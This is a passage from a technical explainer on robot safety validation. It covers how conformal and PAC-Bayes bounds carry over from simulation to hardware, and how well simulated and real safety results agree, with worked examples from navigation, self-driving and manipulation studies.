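Singh and colleagues did not test on hardware. They call the transfer of the force limits to a real robot "the central open question", and list drifting force sensors and differences in contact as problems. Conformal prediction can't answer that question, because it only controls how often the robot exceeds a limit chosen by other means.

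They changed the simulated conditions after calibration in four ways. The typical violation rate stayed below 5% with a more random policy, new objects or a different set of tasks. It rose to 8.7% when they generated the candidate movements with more random noise than in any calibration run.

### Calibrating in simulation and using the threshold on a robot

Since unsafe runs are cheap in simulation, engineers may want to calibrate there and use the threshold on hardware. The simplest correction uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a fixed threshold, "the alarm catches the danger" is one such event, so its probability on hardware can be lower than in simulation by at most d. If it is at least 1 − a on average in simulation, it is at least

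1 − a − d

on average on hardware.

The distance d can be large even if the simulator is accurate in most respects. Suppose 30% of a humanoid's real falls are backward, but the simulator, like the one fitted to Digit, cannot produce a backward fall. Then d is at least 30%, because the probability that a fall is backward differs by that much between simulation and hardware. If d is exactly 30%, an alarm calibrated in simulation to miss 5% of falls may miss up to 35% on hardware.

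To guarantee a miss rate of at most a on the robot, engineers have to calibrate in simulation for a − d, where d is the distance between the simulated and real distributions. If a is 5% and d is 3%, they calibrate for 2%, which takes at least 49 simulated falls instead of 19. Simulating the extra falls takes very little compute. If d is 5% or more, only an alarm that is always on can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%.

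#### Counting only harmful shifts

Vincent and colleagues use a distance that is never larger and often much smaller. They look only at one number per run, such as the largest tilt, and compare the share of runs at or below each value x in simulation, F_sim(x), with the share on the real robot, F_real(x). Their shift α is the largest value of

F_sim(x) − F_real(x)

over all x. If the real robot always tilts less than the simulated one, α is zero, because this difference does no harm.

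To find a tilt limit that 99% of real crossings stay within, engineers then look for one that 99% + α of simulated crossings stay within. If α is 0.5%, this takes 598 simulated runs instead of 299 at 95% confidence. For a violation rate, they add α to the upper bound. If α is 1%, the three-in-a-million bound from the walking robot's simulated crossings becomes 1.0003% on hardware.

The researchers tested these bounds in MuJoCo by changing how much the robot's starting state varied, with one setting representing the simulator and others representing reality. For the Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the bound held at least as often as the theory predicted. The theory was too pessimistic when the starting states varied less than in the original setting. For the four-legged Ant, they computed bounds that allowed for shifts of 0, 5, 10 or 15 percentage points in the failure rate. The bound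 kept its stated confidence level whenever the actual shift was within the allowance.

These results support the mathematics, but they do not give a value of α for a physical robot, since both sides of each comparison were simulated. The researchers say that choosing α may be challenging.

In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), Yiqi Zhao, Lars Lindemann and colleagues extend the idea to rules about time, such as "after touching a person, move away within half a second". They write these rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language that also measures by how much a run satisfies a rule. Their monitor predicts the rest of a run, with a margin of error that conformal prediction sets from earlier runs. To cover the shift between design and use, they widen the margin according to an assumed upper limit on the statistical distance between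 the two distributions. If that distance is total variation, this is roughly the same change from a to a − d.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) adapts the detector to new camera images while the robot runs. Their experiments included small physical race cars, and they report that the adapted detectors stayed accurate under distribution shift. The adaptation is practical because it needs no labels, but engineers still need labelled unsafe runs to check whether the miss rate has changed.

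### How anyone would know the size of the shift

Each of these bounds requires a limit on the shift. The obvious way to get one is to run the robot and compare its results with the simulator's, but this takes more hardware runs than the correction saves. By a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the shares measured in n hardware runs may overstate the true ones by up to

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

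with confidence 1 − δ. Even if simulation and hardware agreed perfectly in every measurement, engineers would need about 15,000 hardware runs to show with 95% confidence that α is at most 1%. With 299 hardware runs, they could only show that it is at most about 7%. But those 299 runs are enough to set a 99% limit directly, without a simulator.

Engineers could measure the shift only at the threshold they plan to use, which takes far fewer runs. This is an ordinary hardware test in which they count how many runs exceed the threshold.

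Iyengar, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate how a simulator's error varies between scenarios. For a robot, the scenarios might be kinds of floor, and the error might be the difference between the simulated and real violation rates. On each floor, engineers would run hardware tests and calculate a confidence interval for the real rate. They would then record the largest difference between the simulated rate and any value in that interval. Sorting these differences gives a curve that shows, for example, the error that the simulator stays within on 80% of floors.

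The curve needs a correction because some intervals miss the true rate. Suppose each interval contains the true rate half the time. Among the 20% of floors where the simulator is worst, about half will have a worst-case difference at least as large as the true one. These floors make up about 10% of all floors, so engineers should read the 80% error limit from the 90% point of the curve.

The tests of the method used language models that simulate people's survey answers, not robots. They compared four models with human answers to 235 questions, using about 500 people per question. With only 50 people per question, the curve was far too pessimistic. Few robot teams could do even 50 hardware runs on each of many floors.

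Having fewer scenarios also weakens the guarantee. At 95% confidence, one error term in the theorem lowers the guaranteed share of scenarios by about 11 percentage points with 235 scenarios and about 40 points with 20. A curve from 20 floors that was meant to cover 90% of future floors would be guaranteed to cover only about half of them. Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is often conservative with few scenarios and hope to tighten it.

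The method also assumes that future scenarios come from the same distribution as the measured ones, so a curve measured on laboratory floors would not apply to a restaurant kitchen.

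## A bound computed in an intermediate test stage

Engineers can get a bound that applies where the robot will work by computing it in a test stage that resembles that environment. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* for a quadruped that crosses furnished rooms using a camera. They trained its policy in simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture, then adjusted it in 1,000 rooms that were more realistic, called the Lab. From the Lab results, they calculated a bound on how often the robot should avoid collisions in new rooms, then ran it in ten real rooms.

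The approach copies companies that try out cars on test tracks and robots in test warehouses. In this study, however, the Lab was also a simulation, because the university group lacked the resources to train a robot in hundreds of real rooms.

### The task policy and the backup policy

The robot has a task policy, which drives it towards the goal, and a backup policy, which steers it away from obstacles. Ten times a second, the task policy proposes a forward speed and a turn rate. Before the robot carries out this command, another neural network, the safety critic, predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it does.

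The critic's value Q(o, a) depends on the observation o and the proposed command a. It is negative while the robot keeps its distance and reaches zero at a collision. The switching rule is

- if Q(o, a) ≤ v, carry out the task policy's command
- if Q(o, a) > v, carry out the backup policy's command instead

With v = −0.10, the backup policy takes over when the critic expects the robot to pass within about 10 cm of an obstacle.

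The critic comes from reachability analysis, which defines the value of a command as the worst danger the robot would later face if it then acted as safely as possible. Because this value depends on distance, the critic can learn from near misses as well as collisions.

The critic and the backup policy are learned, so either can be wrong. In one simulated run with a 15 cm margin, the backup policy steered the robot away from its target and towards a wall, and the robot could not get out. The backup policy also can't stop the robot, because its lowest speed is 0.2 m/s, which probably makes tight spaces harder to navigate. In the Lab's test rooms, the robot reached its goal safely in 67.8% of runs with a 5 cm margin, 78.6% with 10 cm and 76.2% with 15 cm.

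### What the team trained at each stage

The policy also takes as input 30 random numbers, which the robot draws at the start of a run and keeps until the end. During the first stage, the team rewarded the task policy for taking recognisably different paths when given different numbers. For example, the robot might pass to the left of a sofa with one draw and to the right with another. Each draw is in effect a separate policy, so the team could adjust the robot's behaviour later by changing how often each draw occurs.

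| Stage | Rooms | Trained | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | 500 simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture | Both policies and the safety critic | The distribution of the random numbers |
| Lab | 1,000 simulated rooms with professionally designed layouts | The distribution of the random numbers | Both policies and the switching rule |
| Real | 10 rooms in one university building | Nothing | Everything |

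### How the PAC-Bayes bound works

The team used the Lab rooms both to adjust the policy and to measure its safety. This normally makes a policy look safer than it is, because the adjustment favours whatever happened to work in those rooms. A PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bound corrects for this by subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustment.

It needs a distribution over policies P₀ that the engineers fix before they see any Lab data, and another, P, that they choose afterwards. Here, P₀ is the distribution from the Sim stage and P is the adjusted one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

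KL(P‖P₀) = the average of ln(P(π)/P₀(π)) over policies π drawn from P

The divergence is zero if the Lab data changed nothing. If P₀ gives equal weight to 148 policies and the engineers pick one of them, the divergence is ln 148, or about 5. Shifting the mean of each of Hsu and colleagues' 30 random numbers by a little over half its original standard deviation gives about the same divergence.

If the N Lab rooms are independent draws from one distribution, then with confidence 1 − δ the average safety rate in new rooms from that distribution is at least

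observed rate − √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

Suppose the robot avoids collisions in 95% of runs in 1,000 Lab rooms and the divergence is 5. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and the logarithm is 8.75. The penalty is the square root of 13.75/2,000, or 8.3 percentage points, so the guaranteed safety rate is about 86.7%. With 100 rooms, the guaranteed rate would be about 70%.

This form is simple but loose when the observed rate is near 100%. The team used a tighter version, which gives about 90.5% for the same example. If the engineers had tested the finished policy once in each of 1,000 new rooms and seen the same 95%, the Clopper-Pearson method would give a lower bound of about 93%. A PAC-Bayes bound is therefore most useful when there are too few rooms to set some aside for a separate test.

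The bound doesn't require the Sim stage to be realistic. If the first simulator is poor, P₀ will favour policies that work badly in the Lab, and the guaranteed rate will be lower but still valid. The bound also holds if the safety critic is inaccurate, because the observed rate already includes any collisions the critic failed to prevent. But the engineers must not use the Lab rooms to design P₀, because the penalty would then be too small.

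Trying several settings in the Lab weakens the guarantee only slightly. If the engineers compare three safety margins there and keep the best, they can divide δ by three, which lowers the guarantee in the example from 86.7% to 86.4%.

### Guaranteed, simulated and real safety rates

Hsu and colleagues compared their method with two others. One used the same kind of bound but had no backup policy. The other, SQRL, had a critic that learned only from collisions, and came with no guarantee. The team counted a run as safe if the robot hit nothing, even if it never reached its goal.

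| Safety rate | With backup policy | Without backup policy | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed at 99% confidence, from 1,000 Lab rooms | 70.8% | 30.4% | None |
| Measured in unseen simulated rooms | 79.4% | 36.7% | 71.3% |
| Measured in 10 real rooms, 30 runs | 86.7% (26 runs) | 43.3% (13 runs) | 66.7% (20 runs) |

(The 86.7% on hardware happens to match the guaranteed rate in the worked example. The paper's text at one point gives 79.4% as the guarantee, but its results table gives 70.8%.)

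To compute the guarantee, the team ran 1,000 draws of the policy in each of the 1,000 Lab rooms, a million simulated runs in total. The formula still uses N = 1,000, because more runs in the same room provide no information about other rooms. In a separate test with more crowded rooms, the guarantee rose from 41.2% with 100 Lab rooms to 57.9% with 500 and 63.0% with 1,000. The rate measured in unseen rooms rose less, from 58.3% to 70.9%, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 8.

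A guarantee of 70.8% is weak for a safety constraint, since it allows collisions in up to 29.2% of runs. It is low mainly because the robot often collided in the Lab. The penalty matters more for a robot that rarely collides. Even if a robot never collided in the Lab, showing a violation rate below 1% with a divergence of 5 would take about 1,400 rooms with the tighter version of the bound and about 80,000 with the simple one.

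The robot had four collisions in 30 hardware runs. These runs alone give a 95% upper confidence bound of 28.0% on its violation rate. At 99% confidence, the level used in the Lab guarantee, the bound is 34.0%. Thirty real runs therefore bound the violation rate almost as tightly as the Lab guarantee does, and they don't depend on a simulator.

The hardware bound assumes independent runs, but the team made three runs in each room, and a robot that hits a stool in one run may well hit it again in another. The four collisions must have happened in two to four rooms. Counting rooms instead of runs, the upper bound on the share of rooms where three runs produce at least one collision is therefore between 51% and 70%.

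The three safe runs that did not reach the goal were all in the same room, which an engineer who counted only collisions would record as a complete success. The backup policy kept steering the robot away from the centre of the room, possibly because of a cluster of desks. When the team reduced the safety margin to 5 cm, the robot reached its goal there.

### Whether the real building resembles the Lab

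The guarantee covers new rooms drawn from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. Hsu and colleagues assume that the real rooms come from this distribution. To make this assumption plausible, they used a dataset of realistic room layouts and furniture, modeled the robot's movements from measurements of the real robot, and matched the simulated camera to the real one.

But they also discarded many layouts as too crowded for the robot. The remaining rooms had at least a metre between pieces of furniture and around the start and the goal. The guarantee doesn't apply to an office with half-metre gaps between its desks, because such an office is not a draw from this distribution.

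The team chose the ten real rooms because their furniture and difficulty were similar to the Lab's, so the results are evidence about rooms that already looked suitable. Hsu and colleagues say the hardware results validate the guarantee. If the robot's true safety rate in those rooms were only the guaranteed 70.8%, it would have four or fewer collisions in 30 independent runs 3.7% of the time, so the true rate there is probably higher. The runs provide little evidence about the rest of the building, and less about other buildings.

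They also point out that earlier robots certified this way met their bounds on hardware. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018), which introduced the framework, guaranteed that a drone would cross at least 88.6% of new obstacle courses without a collision. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in a netted area. A drone with a true success rate of only 80% would do at least that well about one time in five, so the trials could easily have missed a shortfall.

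Even if the Lab contains rooms like those in the building, the guarantee applies only to the robot's average performance across the Lab's rooms. The robot will collide more often in a building where difficult rooms are more common than in the Lab. Engineers could lower the guarantee to allow for this distribution shift, just as they can adjust a conformal threshold, but they would need to know its size.

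Another solution is to use real data in the stage where the bound is computed. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) builds P₀ from artificially generated environments and chooses P using a real-world dataset. Errors in the artificial environments can then loosen the bound but not invalidate it. Hsu and colleagues' method would have the same advantage with a physical Lab, but repeating their million runs there, at up to 20 seconds each, could take 231 days of continuous driving. With far fewer runs per room, the bound would be looser. Hsu and colleagues suggest that companies with large test sites or fleets could do this kind of training.

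### What the Lab adds if the building is different

If the building does not resemble the Lab, the 70.8% no longer applies, but the Lab stage can still make the robot safer. When Hsu and colleagues ran tests in small simulated rooms, policies that had skipped the Lab adjustment collided or failed to reach the goal more often, by 16%, 8% and 14% in three settings. Skipping the Sim stage and training only in the Lab increased violations during Lab training, each of which would be a real collision in a physical Lab, by 60%, 11% and 65%.

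Lab tests can also keep a bad policy off the hardware. The version without a backup policy collided in 63% of unseen simulated rooms, which was good reason to expect many collisions in real rooms. It collided in 17 of 30 runs there. A good Lab result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the real building may contain hazards that the Lab lacks.

Engineers can also use the Lab to choose between policies. The three methods ranked in the same order in the simulated and real rooms, but the difference between the best two on hardware, 26 safe runs against 20, could be due to chance. Two equally safe policies would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 6% of the time.

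To bound the violation rate in the building itself, engineers still need runs there that follow the operating distribution.

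## Whether simulated and real safety results agree

Engineers can check a simulator's safety results with paired runs, which carry out the same scenario in simulation and on hardware. If the simulated and hardware results usually agree on which runs are unsafe, engineers have some reason to trust the simulator in similar scenarios that are impractical to run on hardware. But a simulator can correctly identify the most dangerous scenario, or the safest policy, and still get the violation rate wrong.

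### A pedestrian crossing at GoMentum Station

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated and real safety results for a self-driving car. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and built a simulated copy of it, called a digital twin. The simulated and real cars ran the same open-source driving software, Apollo.

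In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway, and then walks on. Three parameters define each test case:

- how long after the car sets off the pedestrian starts to walk (7 to 15 seconds)
- how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating (4 to 7 metres)
- how long the pedestrian hesitates (1 to 3 seconds)

The researchers wrote the safety constraint in metric temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what happens over time:

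G(distance > 2.5 m)

G means "at every moment". The safety score of a run is the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, minus 2.5 m, so a negative score is a violation. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its side is 0.95 m, so at a score of zero the pedestrian's centre is about 40 cm from the car if the pedestrian is directly in front, but more than 1.5 m away if the pedestrian is beside the door.

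They drew 1,294 test cases at random from these ranges and simulated them. About 2% violated the constraint. They then plotted the scores against the parameters and picked seven cases to run on the track. Two had failed in simulation. Three were marginal, meaning they had passed but lay close to failing cases in the plot. The last two were safe and had only safe neighbours.

On the track, a motor-driven platform pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario, and about 25 runs took another half day. The team completed 23 runs.

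| Test case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failing 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
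| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and the car hit the dummy in one of those five. Fourteen of the 15 track runs (93.3%) of cases that had passed in simulation stayed safe.

### What the 23 track runs leave undecided

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the first result, 5 of 8, is 24% to 91%. A simulated failure could therefore predict a real one anywhere from about a quarter of the time to nearly every time. For 14 of 15, the interval is 68% to nearly 100%. These intervals assume independent runs, but the 23 runs came from only seven test cases, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

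The results are still good evidence that the simulator can find dangerous cases. The two cases that failed in simulation had the highest shares of unsafe runs on the track. If the simulation and track results were unrelated, this would happen one time in 21. This is useful for choosing what to test on an expensive track, because only about 2% of randomly chosen cases failed in simulation.

Cases that passed in simulation make up 98% of all cases, so even a low violation rate among them adds many violations. On the track, 5 of 8 runs were unsafe after a simulated failure and 1 of 15 after a simulated pass. If these rates held for all cases, the car would violate the constraint in about 7.8% of runs, compared with 2% in simulation, and more than four-fifths of its violations would come from cases that had passed in simulation.

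This estimate is probably too high, because ten of the 15 runs came from marginal cases. But even if only 1% of the runs that passed in simulation were unsafe, they would account for about 44% of all violations. To show with 95% confidence that the unsafe share of simulated passes is at most 1%, the team would have to draw cases at random from those that passed and complete 299 runs without a violation. That would take 12 half days at 25 runs each.

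Even the simulated 2% applies only to the distribution the researchers chose, in which every start delay, walking distance and hesitation within the ranges is equally likely, which isn't true of real pedestrians.

### Why the same test case gave different distances

The most worrying result is the unsafe run among the marginal cases, in which the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian on the track. In the simulation of the same case, it stayed 5.85 m away, farther than in one of the two cases chosen as safe. The simulated distance did not indicate the risk, but the case's position near failing cases in the plot did. When engineers choose which simulated passes to test on hardware, they should therefore consider the results of nearby cases as well as each case's own score.

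Repeated runs of the same case also varied a lot. In the second marginal case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m, partly because an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. If the car is moving at 5 m/s and the operator presses the button a second late, the car is 5 m further along when the dummy starts. The track run is then a slightly different scenario from the simulated one, so a disagreement caused by the delay doesn't mean that the simulator is wrong.

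To separate the two sources of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track recordings five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. The simulated paths resembled the real ones, but the car turned more sharply in simulation, perhaps because the simulator did not model the slight uphill slope correctly. They also compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two movements in space and time. The average distance between simulated and real paths was 5 to 11, where 1 corresponds to an error of a metre or a second. A small enough distance could allow a guarantee to transfer from simulation to the track, but the safest of the seven simulated cases cleared the 2.5 m limit by only 3.45 m, so a deviation of 5 m could use up its whole margin.

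The team also replayed the track recordings to find the causes of the unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it had alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and driving on. In the remaining run, it had wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The researchers did not report causes for the simulated failures, so a case that failed both in simulation and on the track may have failed for different reasons. In that case, a fix developed in the simulator might not prevent the real failure.

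### Simulated robots that slid along walls

A simulator can also be too forgiving, and a policy can learn to exploit that. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found this in Habitat, a simulator for training robots to navigate buildings. Habitat had hosted a public competition that year, and they wanted to know whether policies that did well in it would also do well on a real robot.

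Nine policies trained in simulation were tested on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a 6.5 by 10 m room. Cardboard obstacles formed three layouts, each of which was scanned into the simulator. Each policy drove five routes per layout, three times each, in both the room and the simulator, for 405 real and 405 simulated runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal in at most 200 steps.

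They also calculated success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed run scores zero, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path the robot took.

With the competition's settings, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for SPL, where 1 means perfect linear agreement and 0 means none.

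A large part of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, and the policies learned to use this to cut corners. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end, so a robot that slid around a corner got credit for a path through the wall. On the real LoCoBot, bump sensors stop the robot when it touches something. *Out of the Box* (2021), which also moved policies from Habitat to a LoCoBot, likewise found that simulated agents often exploited sliding.

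Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 simulator settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. It also reduced the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order by SPL from nine to five, out of 36.

The researchers chose this setting using the same nine policies on which they reported the improvement, so the correlation for new policies would probably be lower. The margin of error is also wide because there were only nine policies. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.844 is about 0.41 to 0.97. The improvement is still more believable than the numbers alone would suggest, because the researchers identified sliding as the simulated behaviour that was impossible on the robot.

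The researchers say that policies that learned to slide fail disastrously on a real robot, but the three policies trained with sliding had an average real SPL of 0.61, slightly above the 0.55 of the six trained without it. The two groups also trained with different amounts of movement error, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. Still, the results suggest that sliding distorted the simulator scores more than it separated good policies from bad ones.

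For safety, the definition of success is a more important problem. A run failed for collisions only if the robot had more than 40, a limit meant to protect it from damage, so a run with 39 collisions could count as a success both in simulation and in reality. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) adopted the same limit and also turned sliding off. The higher correlation shows that the improved simulator predicts which policies reach their goals, but it is not direct evidence of how often they hit things on the way. Engineers who care about collisions should count every contact in both simulated and real runs, and should check before training what happens to a simulated robot when it hits something.

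### Three measures of agreement

Kadian and colleagues' measure is the Pearson correlation. If policy i has a result x_i in simulation and y_i on hardware, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, it is

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope and height.

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of results. It is 1 if the policies rank in the same order in simulation and on hardware.

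Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, pointed out weaknesses in both the Pearson and Spearman correlations. The Pearson correlation penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if its scores are not linearly related to the real ones, and small errors can change it drastically when the policies perform about equally well. The Spearman correlation treats all ranking errors alike, even though swapping two nearly equal policies matters much less than ranking a bad policy above a good one.

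The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly a simulator misranks policies. "Violation" here means a ranking error, not a broken safety constraint. For each pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, the error is the difference between their real results, |y_i − y_j|. Engineers find the largest such error for each policy and average these over all policies. The best possible value is zero.

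Suppose engineers measure the violation rates of four walking policies.

| Policy | Violation rate on hardware | Violation rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.5% |
| B | 4% | 1% |
| C | 6% | 1.5% |
| D | 8% | 2% |

The simulator ranks the policies perfectly and the points lie on a straight line, so both correlations are 1 and the MMRV is 0. But every simulated violation rate is a quarter of the real one. If the robot may violate the constraint in at most 2.5% of runs, all four policies pass in simulation but only A passes on hardware.

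If the simulator instead swapped the rates for C and D, the Spearman correlation would fall to 0.8 and the MMRV would be one percentage point. Swapping A and D would give a correlation of −0.8 and an MMRV of five points. The measures therefore detect ranking errors and show how serious they are, but they can't detect that all the rates are too low.

Li and colleagues designed their simulated tests to help researchers improve policies, which mainly requires knowing which of two policies is better. They did not aim to reproduce real results exactly. A safety limit is an absolute number, so engineers who want to check one also have to compare the simulated and real rates.

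*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robot policies in a simulator, also uses the mean bias error, the average of the simulated results minus the real ones. For the four walking policies, it is −3.75 percentage points, so the simulator understated their rates on average. However, errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a simulator that understated D's rate by six points and overstated each of the others by two would have a mean bias error of zero. For safety, engineers should also report the largest understatement for any policy.

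The MMRV can be misleading when constraint violations are rare, because it can't exceed the largest difference between any two policies' real violation rates. If all the policies violate a constraint in 0% to 2% of runs, the MMRV is at most 0.02, even if the simulator ranks them in reverse order. For task success, where rates may range from 10% to 90%, a value of 0.02 would be excellent.

Combining results from different conditions can also inflate the Pearson correlation. Suppose policy A falls in 20% of crossings on wet tile and 2% on a dry floor, and policy B falls in 18% and 1%. The simulator gives 18% and 1% for A, and 20% and 2% for B. Its rates make A look safer on both floors, although B is. The correlation over the four pairs of rates is still 0.98, because wet tile is much more dangerous than a dry floor both in simulation and in reality. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations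 over 16 combinations of method and task, so differences in task difficulty could inflate them in the same way. It also reports the MMRV, which measures ranking errors on individual tasks.

### Agreement on task success in 2026

Recent work uses these measures mostly for robot arms that follow written instructions, and the correlations can be very high. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. They compared simulated success rates for picking up objects with results from 752 real trials run by other laboratories, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. For opening and closing things such as drawers, the correlations were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

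The simulated and real trials took place in different scenes, so they were not paired runs. The simulator counted a pick as successful if the robot lifted the object at least a centimetre, while the real trials gave credit for partial success.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports more uneven results from testing five policies on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real arm, with 1,115 real trials in total. The tests varied the lighting and image quality, object positions, instruction wording, and the objects themselves.

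| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Average Pearson correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.030 |

The averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the lighting and image quality changed. Chance also has a large effect with only five policies, since two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The real rankings are uncertain as well. Each policy had only about 45 real trials for each kind of change, so its success rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

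Li and colleagues had reported a strong correlation in about 1,500 trials for their simulator, SIMPLER, the weakest of the three here. *AutoEval* (2025), which automated tests on a real arm, also found that its own results tracked human-run tests more closely than SIMPLER's did. Both later studies added tasks or scenes of their own. A high correlation therefore applies to the policies and tasks it was measured on, and a team with a new task should measure it again.

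The practical recipe also includes a check of whether policies failed for the same reasons in each simulator as in the real world. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changed positions. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena changed positions hurt performance most. A safety team could run the same check on different types of floor. If a walking robot falls mostly on wet tile in simulation but mostly on loose rugs in the real world, its simulated fall rate isn't much use, even if it happens to match the real one.

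Fine-tuning the policies on a small amount of data from REALM raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator became worse than before at showing which changes did the most damage, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated tasks. For safety evidence, engineers would also have to run the fine-tuned policy on the robot, since it differs from the original.

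A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their rates wrong, as in the example of the four walking policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used a video-generating model as a simulator to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. Compared with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. Underestimating task success is a cautious error, but underestimating the rate of safety violations would be dangerous.

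### Falls, collisions and forces in both worlds

The correlations in these studies are for task success. *SimFoundry* (2026), another simulator for robot policies, calculates them from success rates or rewards. None of these correlations measures how well a simulator predicts how often a robot will fall, collide or exceed a force limit. Other studies may have measured this, but the 2026 results for picking up objects can't substitute for those measurements.

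The Gemini Robotics Team looked for safety problems by editing images of real scenes to add hazards, then running the policies on those scenes in the video model. They reproduced some of the dangerous behaviour they found on the real robot, which shows that the video model can reveal real hazards. To estimate how often it misses one, the team would also have to test the real robot in scenes where the simulated robot behaved safely.

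A few of the studies already described contain enough data to calculate roughly how well simulated and real safety results agree. The Pearson correlation between safety rates in unseen simulated rooms and in real ones is 0.96 for Hsu and colleagues' three navigation methods. But with only three methods, the two sets of rates would give the same ranking one time in six even if they were unrelated, and the high correlation comes mostly from one method that collided far more often than the others. For one of the other two methods, the simulated safety rate was almost five percentage points higher than the real one.

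The GoMentum results allow a similar calculation for a safety metric, across test cases instead of policies. The Pearson correlation between the smallest distance in simulation and the average smallest distance on the track is 0.67 over the seven cases. The 95% interval is about −0.16 to 0.95, so the data don't rule out zero correlation. The average distance on the track was larger than the simulated one in six of the seven cases, but in the other, the third marginal case, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian. An engineer who compared only averages might still conclude that the simulator was conservative.

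The Jackal and SPiDR experiments also compared safety in simulation and on hardware, but with too few policies for a correlation.

It is hard to measure whether simulated and real violation rates agree, partly because good policies rarely violate constraints. Engineers need about 2,300 runs of each policy to reliably distinguish a 1% violation rate from a 2% rate. If they run five policies 50 times each and all have a 1% violation rate, they can expect two or three violations in total, which isn't enough to rank the policies.

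A safety metric such as the largest tilt or the peak contact force is more practical, because every run produces a value. A team that already compares task success in simulation and on hardware could record the peak force in the same runs with little extra work, then check whether simulated forces are consistently too low and by how much. It should look at the highest forces separately, because a simulator may be accurate for gentle contacts but wrong for hard ones. An overall correlation could hide this error, because it depends mostly on the gentle contacts that make up most of the data.

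If the simulated and real metrics also correlate well across paired runs of a single policy, engineers can use simulated runs to reduce the number of hardware trials they need.

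## Combining a few hardware runs with many simulated ones

A few dozen hardware runs may happen to include unusually difficult or easy crossings, making the walking robot's average performance look worse or better than it is. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a simulator to estimate this effect and correct for it. They replay each hardware run in simulation, which makes it a paired run, and then simulate many more scenarios without running them on hardware.

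### Correcting for a lucky draw

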